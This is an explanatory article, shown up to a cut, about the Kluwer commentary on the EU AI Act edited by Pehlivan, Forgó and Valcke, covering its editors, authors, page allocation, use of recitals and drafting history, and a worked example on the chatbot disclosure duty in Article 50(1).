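# "The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary", edited by Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke

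## What is this book, and why was it written?

*The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary* (2024) is a legal reference book on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, Nikolaus Forgó and Peggy Valcke edited it for Kluwer Law International, an imprint of Wolters Kluwer. More than eighty contributors comment on the law article by article, from Article 1 on its subject matter to Article 113 on its entry into force.

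The University of Vienna's record for one chapter, *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* (2024), gives 22 November 2024 as the publication date. The library of the Medical University of Vienna lists the e-book under 2025, as does a footnote in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), but both years refer to the same book. Jure, a Swedish bookseller, lists the hardback at 1,468 pages, and Sack, a German one, at 1,512. The higher figure probably includes the front matter, since the preface starts on page xliii and the difference is 44 pages.

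### The law and its parts

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without needing national legislation to adopt it. Its first recital, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), gives the purpose as a uniform legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI systems in the EU, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 3 adds that some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and that diverging national rules could have fragmented the single market. Binding law was unusual at the time. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

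How much the Act demands depends on the risk that a use of AI carries. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. Social scoring is one. Another is the untargeted scraping of internet or CCTV material to build facial recognition databases. The list had eight bans when the book came out and has nine now.
- **High risk.** Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses applicants for loans belongs here, as does AI in robot-assisted surgery. Such systems may go on the market, but they must meet the Act's most detailed requirements, among them rules on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight.
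- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty is openness towards the people affected, under Article 50. The article covers interactive AI systems, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, deep fakes, and synthetic text that informs the public on matters of public interest, in the summary by Gils (2024), in *A Detailed Analysis of Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.
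- **Minimal or no risk.** The Commission's view is that most AI systems pose limited to no risk.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have their own rules in Chapter V. A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system professionally. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is normally a deployer, so its duties differ from those of the firm that built the tool.

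The AI Act consists of recitals, articles and annexes. The recitals are numbered paragraphs that give reasons for the rules. They are not binding, but a court may read them to work out what an article is meant to achieve. The 113 articles lay down the rules. The annexes are as binding as the articles and hold lists and technical detail that would clutter them. For instance, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation, and Annex XI sets out what it must contain. Annex XIII contains the criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk under Article 51, according to the list of annexes from EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency.

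### What a commentary does

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its lawyer has to establish whether the software counts as high-risk under Article 6 and Annex III of the AI Act, whether the company is the provider or someone further along the supply chain has taken over that role, and what Article 17 means by a quality management system. When a law is new, there are no judgments or regulators' decisions to consult, so the lawyer has to work from the wording, the definitions, the recitals, the drafting history and older laws that use the same terms. A commentary collects this material article by article and argues for an interpretation of each. It has no legal authority, so its influence depends on how good its arguments are and how often other lawyers rely on it.

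*AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary*, by the Grenoble research group Chair AI Regulation, describes two chapters that give an idea of what this involves. According to the group, Theodoros Karathanasis's chapter on Article 17 explains the article's requirements and their legal background in international standards and existing EU legislation. It clarifies how the article applies to financial institutions and public authorities. It ends with conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, and discusses notified bodies, the organisations designated to carry out such checks. Stavros Tsipras's chapter on Article 16, which lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, compares the EU's approach with similar legislation in Canada, Brazil and China. These summaries come from the institute where both chapter authors work, so they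 are useful for learning what the chapters cover but are weaker evidence of their quality.

### The editors

Pehlivan is a practising technology lawyer. In 2024 he co-led the telecommunications, media, technology and intellectual property group in the Madrid office of the law firm Linklaters, according to Linklaters' *Ceyhun Pehlivan*. Before that he ran Philips's company-wide programme for complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He has since left Linklaters and founded a small firm in Madrid, as Indigo reports in *Tech boutique Cornerstone Counsel launches in Madrid*. He also teaches at IE Law School and the Complutense University of Madrid, according to the faculty page for IE University's *Leading Legal Transformation*.

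In 2018 he approached the book's publisher, Wolters Kluwer, with the idea for a journal, the *Global Privacy Law Review*, which he went on to edit. In a company profile published shortly before the journal's launch in 2020, he complained that legislation takes years while technology changes daily. He called the GDPR excellent but technologically outdated on arrival. His complaint also applies to any book that explains a technology law, though he was not speaking about the AI Act.

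Forgó is professor of IT and intellectual property law at the University of Vienna and heads its Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law, after seventeen years as a professor in Hannover, according to his CV on the university's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó*. He is also an expert member of Austria's AI Advisory Board and its Data Protection Board, and in 2021 he published a commentary on the GDPR with Lukas Feiler and Michaela Nebel, according to the university's profile *Nikolaus Forgó*. The same three wrote a much shorter commentary on the AI Act, *The EU AI Act*, which is easy to confuse with this book in a library catalogue because both have Forgó's name and the subtitle "A Commentary".

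Valcke is a professor of law and technology, now part-time, at KU Leuven in Belgium and co-director of its research centre CiTiP. In January 2024, about ten months before the book appeared, she joined the executive board of the Belgian telecoms and postal regulator BIPT, according to IViR's *Prof. P. Valcke*. *The Council*, from BIPT's annual report for 2025, still lists her there, in charge of legal affairs, staff and network security. She also led Belgium's delegation to the Council of Europe committee that negotiated the Framework Convention, an international treaty on AI, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Peggy Valcke*.

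### The stated aims

The book has a preface and two forewords. The aims that follow come from the publisher's promotional description, which Forgó's department in Vienna reproduces in its publication list.

The first reason it gives is that the Act is hard to understand: "grasping its subtleties and intricacies poses a formidable challenge". This seems fair, since the Act's full title alone lists nine other EU laws that it amends, on subjects from aviation security to consumer lawsuits, and its rules started to apply on several dates. Finding out what one article requires often means following references to definitions in Article 3, an annex and an older product safety law.

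The publisher also describes the book as "likely shaping the Act's interpretation and application in courts", and addresses it first to lawyers and judges, then to people who build or work with AI, then to policymakers. The publisher hopes that governments outside Europe will learn from the EU's approach when they write their own AI laws, and that the contributors' opinions will help shape those laws. The description gives no evidence for any of this influence, and could not have done so in November 2024. Still, the aim of guiding courts makes sense, because national judges were going to face questions about the Act before any higher court had answered them, and the first such questions arrived almost at once.

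### From adoption to publication

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The member states' governments, in the Council, agreed their position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. According to the European Sources Online chronology, Parliament formally approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. During the negotiations, in May and July 2023, Pehlivan (2023) reported for Linklaters on a vote in Parliament's committees and on Spain's plan to close a deal by the end of that year.

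The last steps came quickly:

| Date (2024) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 June | Parliament and Council sign the Act |
| 14 June | Date on Thomas Gils's draft chapter on Article 50 |
| 12 July | The Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, publishes the Act |
| 1 August | The Act enters into force |
| 22 November | Wolters Kluwer publishes the commentary |

The finished book appeared 133 days after the Act was published in the Official Journal. That is too little time to plan, write and print some 1,500 pages by more than eighty people, and the draft by Gils confirms that at least one author started earlier. The draft is dated the day after the Act was signed, four weeks before official publication, and is described as a chapter for a commentary due in the third or fourth quarter of 2024. The chapter takes up pages 776 to 823 of the book, according to the citation in Barata Mir. Such a detailed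 analysis takes at least weeks to write, so Gils was presumably working from the text that Parliament had approved in March, or from something close to it. It is unclear how many of the others did the same. The book reprints the official version of 12 July, so the editors had the final wording before they went to press.

The commentary came out quickly enough for lawyers to use it before the Act's rules began to apply. The Act was already in force, but the bans and general provisions applied only from 2 February 2025, and most of the rest was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*. A later amendment has moved some dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. The commentary was published ten weeks before the first bans took effect, which gave an employer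 with emotion recognition software in its offices that long to find out whether it had to switch the software off. The chapter on Article 5, which contains the bans, is nearly ninety pages long.

The commentary had no practice or court rulings to describe. On 25 November 2024, three days after its publication, a district court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to interpret the Act. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a mobile phone company, Yettel Bulgaria, was suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected that a machine had calculated them. The Bulgarian judge sent seventeen questions, which the Official Journal's notice *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists in full. One was whether Article 86, on the right to an explanation of individual decisions, lets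 a court demand the source code and the algorithm behind an invoice. The commentary has a chapter on Article 86, so a judge might have consulted it in a dispute like this.

The Court of Justice has been slow to provide answers. In July 2025 the same judge sent it another request in the same dispute. The court dismissed the request that December as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information, according to the notice *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026), the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith knew of only two cases before any EU court that directly invoked the Act's substantive provisions. Both concerned Article 86, and he expected neither to succeed on that basis.

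The Commission had not yet published any guidelines either. These are non-binding documents that explain how the Commission interprets parts of the Act, and companies pay close attention to them because the Commission also enforces some of the rules. The first guidelines, on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system, came out in February 2025. Those on Article 50 came out on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the article began to apply (DLA Piper, 2026). By then Gils's chapter had been in print for twenty months. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on the most advanced general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to its AI Act Service Desk.

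The gap probably matters most in the chapters on provisions that leave the substance to later documents. Article 40 relies on technical standards, Article 56 on codes of practice and Article 96 on the guidelines. An author writing in 2024 could explain who would draw up these documents and by what procedure, but could only guess at their content. Michèle Finck's later commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, had more material to draw on, and its publisher says it covers implementing acts and "emerging soft law" as well as the text of the Act.

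### The companion volume

Two months after the commentary, in January 2025, its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, released a second book by the same editors, *AI Governance and Liability in Europe: A Primer* (2025). Forgó's department announced the book on 6 February in the University of Vienna's *AI Governance and Liability in Europe* (2025), along with an event on AI literacy and governance later that month.

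Someone new to the subject would do better to start with the first half of the Primer, which is for reading through, than with the commentary, which is for looking things up. The seven chapters in that half include a general introduction by Pehlivan and cover international frameworks for AI, the Council of Europe's convention, the expert group whose work preceded the AI Act, the Act's origins, its relation to competition law, data protection and intellectual property, and the training of AI on publicly available data. Much of this would not fit naturally in a book that follows the order of the Act's articles.

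The second half is another article-by-article commentary, this one on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim damages for harm that AI systems cause. On 11 February 2025, five days after the announcement in Vienna, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal, as Parsa notes in a comment on the Yettel case.

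## How is the book organised, and who wrote it?

Each of the Act's 113 articles has its own commentary, signed by the one to three people who wrote it. The contents list has no chapters on the thirteen annexes, so a reader who needs Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, has to start from an article that refers to it, such as Article 6 or 7.

Two forewords and a preface precede the commentaries. The forewords are by Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the European Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, who led Parliament's work on the bill and negotiated on its behalf with the member states. Benifei's is titled "AI Act: A European Way for Artificial Intelligence". Each foreword is about two pages long, which leaves little room for legal analysis. They associate the book with the people who negotiated the law, which probably helps to sell it, but a court is unlikely to rely on a politician's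 foreword to decide what an article means.

### Where the pages go

According to the table of contents, the commentary on Article 71 ends on page 1,038. Up to that point, the space divides as follows:

| Subject | Articles | Pages | Average per article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General provisions | 1–4 | 104 | 26 |
| Banned practices | 5 | 88 | 88 |
| High-risk systems | 6–49 | 583 | 13 |
| Transparency | 50 | 48 | 48 |
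| General-purpose AI models | 51–56 | 54 | 9 |
| Support for innovation | 57–63 | 99 | 14 |
| Governance | 64–70 | 50 | 7 |
| EU database of high-risk systems | 71 | 12 | 12 |

If the main text has 1,468 pages, at most 430 are left for the other 42 articles, or about ten pages each. *Article 89* (Schäfer, 2024) has ten pages and its companion on Article 88, also by Schäfer, has nine, which fits that estimate.

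High-risk systems take up about 40% of the book and 39% of the Act's articles, so the editors have mostly kept the law's proportions, with some odd results. Few organisations will apply to become a notified body, but the twelve articles on these bodies and the authorities that appoint them (Articles 28 to 39) get 92 pages, slightly more than the bans and far more than the chapter on general-purpose AI models. Article 48, on the CE mark that shows a product meets EU requirements, gets eleven pages, one more than Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks.

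Because the book follows the Act's order, a lawyer with a question about Article 37, on challenges to a notified body's competence, will find six pages on it (651 to 656). A thematic book might have given the article only a footnote, but it could have covered notified bodies in twenty pages and spent the rest on cybersecurity.

The authors still had some freedom over length. The chapter on Article 3, whose 68 definitions decide who and what the Act covers, has 38 pages, or little more than half a page per definition. The eight bans in Article 5 have eleven pages each on average. The commentary on Article 16 has 51 pages, although the article mainly lists duties that other articles spell out, such as the quality management system in Article 17 and the registration duty in Article 49. The book therefore covers many of the duties of providers of high-risk systems twice, in chapters by different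 people.

### The authors

The editors divided the Act's 113 articles among 82 authors, which matches the publisher's "more than eighty". Pehlivan is the only editor among them. He signs the commentary on Articles 102 to 109, which amend eight older laws on vehicles, ships, trains and aviation, and on Article 113, which covers the Act's entry into force.

Some teams wrote on long runs of articles, which should keep the reading of closely related provisions consistent. Žiga Škorjanc and Kai Korte covered Articles 28 to 34, and Matthias Schmidl and Andreas Rohner covered all seven articles on governance. The division of Articles 74 to 77 is harder to explain. Laura Drechsler and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou wrote on Articles 74 (market surveillance) and 77 (authorities that protect fundamental rights), while Nikolas Smirra wrote on Articles 75 and 76.

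Many of the authors are academics. Quentin Schäfer's chapters are in the University of Strathclyde's research portal. Two French research programmes partly funded the chapters by Theodoros Karathanasis and Stavros Tsipras, which are attributable only to their authors, according to *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary*.

Toby Bond and Shima Abbady, who wrote on Articles 51 and 52, are among the practising lawyers. Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act* (2024), a flyer for clients, lists both in the law firm's AI Act working group, Bond in the United Kingdom and Abbady in the Netherlands. Lutz Riede, who wrote on six articles with Oliver Talhoff, is a partner at Freshfields, another international firm.

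Three authors work for public authorities. Klaus Steinmaurer, who wrote on Article 21, is a managing director of RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator. Schmidl has headed Austria's Data Protection Authority since January 2024, after ten years as its deputy head, according to UFL's *Dr. Matthias Schmidl*. Anna Buchta wrote on all three articles about penalties. She leads the policy and consultation unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, according to the EDPS's *Anna Buchta*.

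The contributors also include at least two judges. Maja Brkan, who co-wrote the chapter on Article 86, has been a judge at the EU's General Court since July 2021, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Members*. Notin's *Jueces robots y sentencias automáticas* describes Carlota Cuatrecasas, who wrote on Article 93, as an investigating judge in Martorell, near Barcelona. She belonged to a group that studied how Spanish courts could automate some tasks.

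The editors recruited partly from their own circles. The University of Vienna lists two of the book's chapters under Forgó's department, one by Katarzyna Barud and Hande Özkayagan Prändl and one by Barud and Clara Saillant. The three worked on six articles of the Act between them. The university also lists the chapter on Article 60, by Thomas Binder and Iris Eisenberger. Lukas Feiler, who wrote on the definitions with Beat König, co-wrote two other commentaries with Forgó. Buchta was once a researcher at the Leuven centre that Valcke now co-directs. These connections are normal for a book that needed 82 specialists at short notice, and they are little evidence of the chapters' quality. They may help to explain why Austria is so well represented.

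### One question, seven teams

Fourteen articles (51 to 56, 88 to 94 and 101) set out what the Act requires of a company that has trained a large language model and who can punish the company. Seven teams, ten people in all, wrote the commentaries on these articles.

The company would start with Bond and Abbady, because its duties depend on whether its model counts as one with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). This is the total number of operations, not the number per second, as the Bird & Bird flyer has it. Nynke Elske Vellinga and Jeanne Mifsud Bonnici cover the duties in 33 pages. Every provider must, in principle, document its model, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic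 risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

The enforcement rules come much later in the book. Schäfer explains Article 88, which puts the Commission in charge of enforcement, and Article 89 on monitoring. Riede and Talhoff cover the scientific panel's alerts and the Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate a model. Cuatrecasas covers the measures the Commission can request, Arun Kapoor the company's procedural rights, and Buchta the fines.

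This division lets people write about what they know, since few lawyers understand copyright, model evaluation and the procedure for fining a company equally well. Buchta's experience includes litigation before the Court of Justice, which is useful for a chapter on fines that companies will probably challenge there. The match is less obvious for Cuatrecasas, whose work on automation in Spanish courts has little to do with the Commission's powers over AI models.

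Dividing the articles among different contributors risks repetition and inconsistent readings. For example, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a request for documents under Article 91, refuses access for an evaluation under Article 92 or fails to comply with a measure under Article 93. The scope of this power therefore depends on how one reads three articles that Buchta did not write about. If Riede and Talhoff took a narrow view of which documents the Commission may demand, and Buchta assumed a broad one, a provider would get conflicting advice on whether it could safely refuse a request. This example is hypothetical, not a finding about what these chapters contain.

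The law itself makes disagreement more likely. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds many unclear points, tensions and contradictions in the provisions on these models. Christoph Winter, who edits a newer commentary on the same provisions, also thinks that many of the most important ones have more than one reasonable interpretation. His team tries to set out the strongest arguments on each side and to say when a contributor prefers one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). With that approach, two chapters can favour different interpretations without misleading the reader. Michèle Finck's commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, avoids the problem because she is its only author.

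Good editing can catch contradictions too. *Article 74* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) is labelled "peer-review" in the Dutch Open University's research portal, and the University of Vienna labels its department's chapters the same way. Peer review should catch errors within a chapter, but it can catch a conflict between two chapters only if the reviewer saw both, and the labels don't show whether that happened. A careful reader would therefore compare the chapters wherever one article refers to another.

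### Writing about rules one advises on or applies

Lawyers at large firms see the questions that companies ask, which is valuable when a law is too new to have any case law. But their work for clients can also give them a stake in the answers. Bird & Bird advertises that it gave clients "in-depth public affairs support" throughout the legislative process and that this made it intimately familiar with the decisions behind the final text. It gained that knowledge while working for parties with an interest in the outcome. Two of its lawyers explain when a model falls under the stricter rules, a question on which an AI developer would usually prefer a narrow answer. This doesn't show that their chapters are slanted, but it is a reason to check how well they argue for a narrow reading before relying on it.

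Officials may be tempted in the opposite direction. Article 21 obliges providers of high-risk systems to give authorities information and documents on request, and Steinmaurer, who comments on it, helps to run a regulator, RTR. In April 2024, seven months before the book came out, Steinmaurer's *KI-Servicestelle* (2024) presented RTR's new AI service desk and its preparations for the Act. The desk informs the public and supports the Act's implementation, according to RTR's *Service Desk for Artificial Intelligence*. Buchta's position is more delicate, because Article 100 gives her employer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the power to fine EU institutions. Her chapter may be the best available guide to how such an authority thinks, but she writes as an individual, and the authority could decide differently.

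Officials also know what the rules require in practice. Article 70, one of the articles Schmidl covers, obliges member states to give their AI authorities adequate money and staff. In July 2025 his own authority was so short of staff that it had cut business trips to a minimum and commented on draft laws only if they raised fundamental data protection questions, he wrote in its newsletter, DSB (2025). An academic could describe the duty in Article 70 equally well, but would be less likely to know what happens to an authority when a government neglects it.

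Judges who write commentaries might later have to rule on an article they have already interpreted in print, which is a concern. This is unlikely for Brkan, who sits on the General Court, because national courts' questions about the AI Act, including those in the Yettel case on Article 86, go to the Court of Justice. The General Court answers such questions only in a few fields, such as VAT and customs. It would, however, be the first to hear a company's challenge to a Commission fine under Article 101, and the lawyers on both sides could then cite a commentary that one of its judges helped to write.

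## How does it use recitals and legislative history?

A commentary is useful in court only if its arguments follow the methods EU judges use. Judges look at a provision's wording, purpose and context, including the rest of EU law, and may also consider how the provision came about. They can use recitals and drafting papers, but only within limits that the Court of Justice has set in cases about cattle, cheese and seals.

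### What the sources can prove

In the Court of Justice case *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), Swedish prosecutors had charged Gunnar Nilsson and others with breeding cows in a way likely to cause suffering. Nilsson had used semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often need a Caesarean delivery. An EU directive barred member states from blocking semen from bulls that another member state had tested and accepted, as Belgium had done here. The Swedish court asked whether Sweden could make an exception based on a recital about avoiding "any impairment of the pedigree". The Court answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. The Court still considered the recital and found no conflict with the directive, because the tests were meant to keep hereditary defects out of the breed.

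The Court of Justice went further in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), holding that a recital also cannot support an interpretation "clearly contrary" to the wording of the provisions. A German exporter had received an EU refund for cheese sent to Yugoslavia in 1990, and customs later wanted the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. According to a recital, the refunds were calculated for products "intended for direct consumption". Cheese for processing could therefore qualify despite the recital if it matched one of the product codes in the rules, which the German court had to check.

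The word "clearly" leaves commentators some room to use recitals. A recital can help them decide between two plausible readings of an article, but it cannot add a duty or an exception that has no basis in the article's wording.

The Court of Justice used drafting history in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013). Inuit organisations, hunters and fur traders wanted to challenge an EU regulation that restricted trade in seal products. The EU treaties made this easier if the regulation was a "regulatory act". The judges first concluded from the text that this term had to be narrower than "acts" in general. They then turned to papers from 2003, when a convention was drafting a constitution for Europe. The constitution never took effect, but a later treaty copied this clause from it word for word. The papers showed that the drafters had wanted to keep the strict conditions for challenges to legislation,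 and the applicants lost.

The history was convincing in that case partly because the wording had stayed the same. When negotiators have rewritten a clause, an explanation of the old version may be little help to a court interpreting the new one, and may even describe an idea that lawmakers later rejected.

### A text that kept changing

Recitals and legislative history are difficult to use with the AI Act. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 adapted its system of conformity assessment from EU product safety law. The number of articles grew by a third, from 85 in that proposal to 113 in the final Act, while the number of recitals doubled, from 89 to 180. Negotiators who cannot get a sentence into an article sometimes settle for a recital, which their side can later cite almost as if it were an article. A commentator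 has to notice when this happens.

The rules on general-purpose AI changed most, because the 2021 proposal had none. In its December 2022 position, the Council added a part on general-purpose AI systems and left the Commission to specify later how the high-risk requirements would apply to them. Parliament's June 2023 amendments instead placed duties on providers of "foundation models". The negotiators settled on rules for general-purpose AI models, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes as a parallel track to the older classification by risk.

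The threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes systemic risk, is in neither the Council's position nor Parliament's. It came out of the closed talks in late 2023, which left a thin official record. Commentators can therefore say much less about why lawmakers chose that number than about the origins of conformity assessment. For provisions like Article 51, which contains the threshold, the recitals are the main official explanation.

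### What is known about the chapters

The table of contents lists no chapter on the recitals between the preface and Article 1. Judging by the booksellers' page counts, the preface is only two pages long, which is too short for much discussion of method. The natural place for recitals in this book is therefore under the articles they explain. Michèle Finck's commentary, by contrast, has a separate discussion of the status of recitals.

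That works well for a recital that belongs to one article, but some recitals relate to several. Recital 27, which Barata Mir quotes, defines transparency broadly to include traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and informing deployers and the people affected. Thomas Marquenie comments on record-keeping in Article 12, Ana Maria Correa on information for deployers in Article 13 and Gils on Article 50, while Maja Brkan co-wrote the chapter on the right to an explanation in Article 86. All of them have reason to cite recital 27 and could easily give it different weight.

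It is unclear whether the editors gave the authors a template. According to the summaries in *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary*, the chapters on Articles 16 and 17 both set out the requirements, put them in a wider context and deal with the standards or procedures that companies use to comply. For context, Tsipras makes comparisons to countries such as Brazil and China, while Karathanasis uses earlier EU law and standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But a strict template seems unlikely because the chapters differ so much in length, with only four pages on Article 54.

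These materials would not carry equal weight in court. Earlier EU law is part of an article's context, which is central to how the Court interprets law. ISO standards can help show what engineers meant by a quality management system before lawmakers borrowed the term, but they are hardly decisive. Brazilian or Chinese law is unlikely to settle what an EU article means, although a company that sells in all these markets may find the comparison the most useful part of the chapter.

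In his abstract, Gils describes his approach to Article 50 only in general terms, as a detailed analysis that considers the article's place in the Act and the broader AI policy context. Barata Mir refers readers to Gils's chapter for more on international transparency standards, so it evidently covers those too.

None of these summaries mentions recitals or drafting history, but the chapters may still use them, since lawyers rely on both so routinely that an abstract would hardly mention it. Readers can check how one chapter handles them in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* by Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), a nineteen-page chapter on Article 74 that is free to read in the University of Amsterdam's repository.

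### An example: when is a chatbot obviously a chatbot?

Article 50(1) is a good example of how the sources fit together. Gils's abstract does not include his conclusions on it, so the steps below show the method a commentary applies rather than his own reading.

Suppose "Julia", an AI system shown with a photo of a smiling woman, answers questions about deliveries in an online shop's chat window. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design such a system so that people learn they are interacting with AI. One exception applies if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use. The test is objective, so it does not matter whether one particular customer believed Julia was human. But the wording leaves open how certain the hypothetical person must be, and whether that person is an average internet user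 or an average customer of this shop.

Recital 132 helps explain the duty's purpose by referring to "specific risks of impersonation or deception". This suggests that the duty matters most when a machine could pass for a human, as Julia could. Under the same recital, providers implementing the duty should consider people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, to the extent that the system is intended to interact with them. On a strict reading, this concerns the form of the notice, such as plain language for children, and not whether the provider has to give one.

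In the Commission's 2021 proposal, the rule was in Article 52, and the exception applied if the use of AI was obvious from the circumstances and the context, with no mention of a hypothetical person. The Council added that person in its 2022 position, and the final text kept the addition. Parliament's amendments would also have required the notice to explain, where relevant, which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw the system and who was responsible for its decisions, but Article 50(1) does not include these requirements.

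The Council borrowed its hypothetical person from consumer law. EU courts have long used nearly the same words to describe the "average consumer" in disputes about misleading labels and advertising. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on misleading sales methods, also has a rule for vulnerable groups. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, the standard is an average member of that group. A commentator could use this older law to argue that Julia's provider should consider the shop's actual customers. The law also gives providers some protection, because the average consumer doesn't believe everything.

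The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, also use the average consumer as the starting point and read the exception narrowly. A provider should first work out who is likely to come across the system, including people outside its target audience, and then how attentive an average member of that group is. The exception applies only if there is "almost no doubt left" in that person's mind, and it is not enough that most people know chatbots exist. The Commission takes this view because the exception removes a protection from people and because AI systems are becoming harder to distinguish from humans.

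The Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
| --- | --- |
| Coding assistants available only to professional developers | Helpdesk chatbots whose replies customers may take for human ones |
| In-house assistants for trained staff who know they are using AI | Robotic pets that look and behave much like real animals |
| Computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, if this is clear to all users | Virtual reality with realistic human avatars or voices |

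Julia clearly needs a notice under these guidelines, and the photo weakens the provider's case. The notice has to appear by the time the conversation starts. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough.

In a paper that the technology industry association CCIA published eight months earlier, Barata Mir would give providers more freedom. He calls the exception broad, accepts disclosure in the terms of service as one possible solution, and thinks a very fast and comprehensive answer "clearly points at the use of AI". Julia's provider could then argue that the speed of her replies made it obvious she was an AI. The Commission's position seems stronger here, because the recital is about deception, and a provider that gives its chatbot a human name and face should not be able to rely on customers noticing how fast it replies.

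The guidelines are easier to attack on vulnerable people. If the general public can use a system, and its artificial nature is less obvious to children or elderly users, the European Commission does not allow the provider to rely on the exception. It cites recital 132 for taking such groups into account. But the recital does so only for implementing the duty, and it covers groups with which the system is "intended" to interact, while the guidelines also include groups that are "reasonably likely" to use it. A provider could invoke the Court of Justice's cheese judgment and argue that a recital cannot replace the article's reasonably well-informed person with a poorly informed one. The Commission could reply that the article itself refers to the circumstances and context of use, which include the audience, so the Commission's reading is not clearly contrary to the wording. That reply is convincing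 for a toy shop, but less so for a car parts shop that a few teenagers visit.

The drafting history may favour providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract. The European Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system, and lawmakers did not adopt Parliament's proposal to tell them who was responsible for its decisions. This history is not conclusive, because negotiators drop amendments for many reasons and responsibility for a decision is not quite the same as the identity of an agent's client. The Commission justifies the extra disclosure by the need for transparency and accountability but does not discuss the rejected amendment, so a commentary could usefully do so.

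The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose agents make discreet enquiries for anonymous buyers would therefore have a reasonable argument for keeping the buyer's name out of the notice. Its lawyer would probably still warn that the authorities that enforce Article 50 are likely to start from the Commission's view.

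## How has it been received, and is it still up to date?

No law journal seems to have reviewed the commentary on the open web in the two years since publication, though a review may exist behind a paywall. Pehlivan's own *Global Privacy Law Review* would have been a natural place for one, but praise there would have been hard to take at face value. The journal does cover Kluwer's books on AI. Its sixth volume includes a review of the *International Handbook of AI Law* by Matthias Artzt and three co-authors.

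### Citations, libraries and publicity

The clearest evidence that anyone outside the contributors' own circles has used the book is a footnote in which Barata Mir refers readers to Gils's chapter for background on international standards. This is a modest use, since he doesn't cite Gils when he discusses when it is obvious that a chatbot is a chatbot, and argues instead from the article and recital 132. The footnote also links to the free preprint, so he may not have needed the book itself. Chapters with a free version are probably more likely to be cited than the rest.

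One footnote is a minimum, not a count. A proper count would need the subscription databases that lawyers use, in several languages.

No court opinion or official document is known to cite the commentary. The lack of court citations means little so far, because courts have had hardly any cases on the Act. The Court of Justice also rarely names academic works in its judgments. Its Advocates General, who write advisory opinions before the judges decide, do so more often, so a first citation would be more likely to appear in one of their opinions.

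Libraries have bought the book, which makes it available but doesn't show that readers think well of it. The College of Europe, where many future EU officials study, has the e-book, and the Medical University of Vienna's library recommends it. That recommendation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text under it is the publisher's own promotional description, which also appears in the University of Vienna's record of the book and on the website of the bookseller Sack. The Grenoble group's *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary* is also publicity.

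### Was it the first?

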